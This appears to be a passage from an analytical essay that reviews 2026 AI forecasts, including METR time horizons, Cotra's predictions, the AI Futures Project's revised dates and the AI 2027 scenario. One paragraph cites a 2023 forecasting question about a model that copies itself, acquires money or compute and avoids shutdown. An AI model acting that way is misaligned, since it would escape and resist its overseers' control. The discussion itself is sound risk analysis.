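These comparisons are rough. The 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra is a conversion of a press report's phrase, "about a work week." The result also came from a set of tasks that METR had changed since January, and newer models may do better before the year ends.

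In January, Cotra predicted 24 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20, and she went higher because recent growth looked faster. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, so the outcome so far is at the edge of what she considered likely. She raised her guess to over 100 hours after Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours.

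The horizon would have to double every 3.3 months to go from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 100 hours in ten months. It took about seven months to reach 40 hours, or four months per doubling. At that pace, her January forecast was almost three months too slow, and her March forecast now looks more than five months too fast. She may have given one noisy measurement too much weight, even though she warned against taking it literally.

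Like Cotra in January, METR's staff underestimated progress. The best model measured at the time had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the poll implied a median of a little over 20 hours for the end of 2026. But only ten people answered the question about 32 hours, and events with a 29% chance happen often. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rose faster than its trend, which projected growth from 154 at the start of the year to about 169 at the end. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

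In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measurable quantities in AI 2027 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Preliminary analysis in July raised this to 75%, and the project's August assessment gave a range of 70% to 90%. These overall figures combine very different results. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario predicted by mid-2025, while revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The original graph of time horizons contained an error, so they were moving at 1.04 times the pace the group had intended to predict but only 0.66 times the pace it published.

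The scenario was also wrong about things that have little to do with AI's abilities. In it, China consolidates its AI projects and makes chips a top national priority by mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of this in August.

Progress in 2025 disappointed people who had expected a sudden jump. ryan_greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. That was about 50% faster, but reaching an eight-hour horizon by August would have required nearly two more doublings.

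### Forecast dates that keep moving

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times, so its record also shows how quickly new evidence changes its forecasts. A revision in December 2025 came mainly from better modeling of how AI speeds up research. By the account in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, this changed the group's views more than new evidence did. Later revisions depended more on events:

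| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all forecasters) |
| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

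In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, partly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The November change was more abrupt. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

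They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating self-reported gains in researchers' productivity gave mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gave late 2027, as did some of their other simple methods. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. These dates all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

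Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of those data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A result as unlikely under the model as the 4% figure indicates is evidence against the model, but it is also a reason to check the measurement, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. In February and August, the project judged that AI's contribution to research was well behind the AI 2027 scenario, but in November it put the acceleration five months ahead. Part of the change may come from using a different kind of evidence.

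Other forecasts vary widely around these dates. Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Within the original AI 2027 group, FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. For example, if the others expected them two years after April 2025, FutureSearch expected them around 2031.

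### Speed, order and consequences

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the speed of progress. The AI 2027 scenario was too fast on most of its numbers, Cotra's January forecast was too slow, and her March forecast now looks too fast. Most of these errors amount to a few months of progress. They don't support a simple correction, such as adding two years to every forecast or subtracting two years from every forecast.

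Forecasters also misjudged how unevenly abilities would develop. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks seem to be about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and that a factor well over 100 is plausible. Its author had expected a factor of about four. The 2023 participants likewise thought AI was far more likely to write long programs without bugs than to solve a famous mathematical problem. These errors matter more for the argument about general autonomy than errors about speed do, because they concern how much success on checkable tasks reveals about other work.

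Forecasters have almost no track record yet in predicting what these skills will lead to. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100, and the larger near-term predictions depend on milestones that AI has not reached. The 2023 and 2025 studies also found the widest disagreement about these consequences. Being right about time horizons is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict what happens after companies automate research.

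### Results that would change people's minds

Planning has the clearest stated test. The superforecasters in the 2025 pilot said they would more than double their estimated probability of threefold acceleration if AI beat human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. One participant said RE-Bench results would be weaker evidence because the benchmark doesn't capture novelty and open-ended planning well.

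Cotra notes that a month-long software project often splits into smaller pieces, so a team of agents that could each do 80 hours of work might finish it without any of them planning a month ahead. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. A success would be better evidence about planning if the agents also had to divide up the work themselves.

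None of these forecasters seems to have taken a position on tool use alone. The 2023 question about dangerous abilities comes closest, because a model that copies itself, gets money or computing power, and avoids shutdown has to operate a lot of unfamiliar software, though it also has to plan. If an evaluator found all three abilities, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

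One result on research taste has already changed some forecasts. In August, Lifland and colleagues considered preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. Lifland then raised the rate at which AI's taste improves in the forecasting model. But Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, which uses experts' opinions as its answer key. Someone who defines taste as predicting results and someone who defines it as choosing problems could each cite one of these tests and see no reason to change their mind.

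Patel is the main proponent of the view that forecasts depend on whether AI can learn on the job. He moved his own forecast earlier because of advances in mathematics, though he still thinks models cannot learn on the job. He cites how quickly people master unfamiliar video games to illustrate the gap, without promising to change his mind if AI closes it. A more direct test of his claim would give an agent one real job for six months, without any retraining by the developer, and compare its work in the last month with its work in the first.
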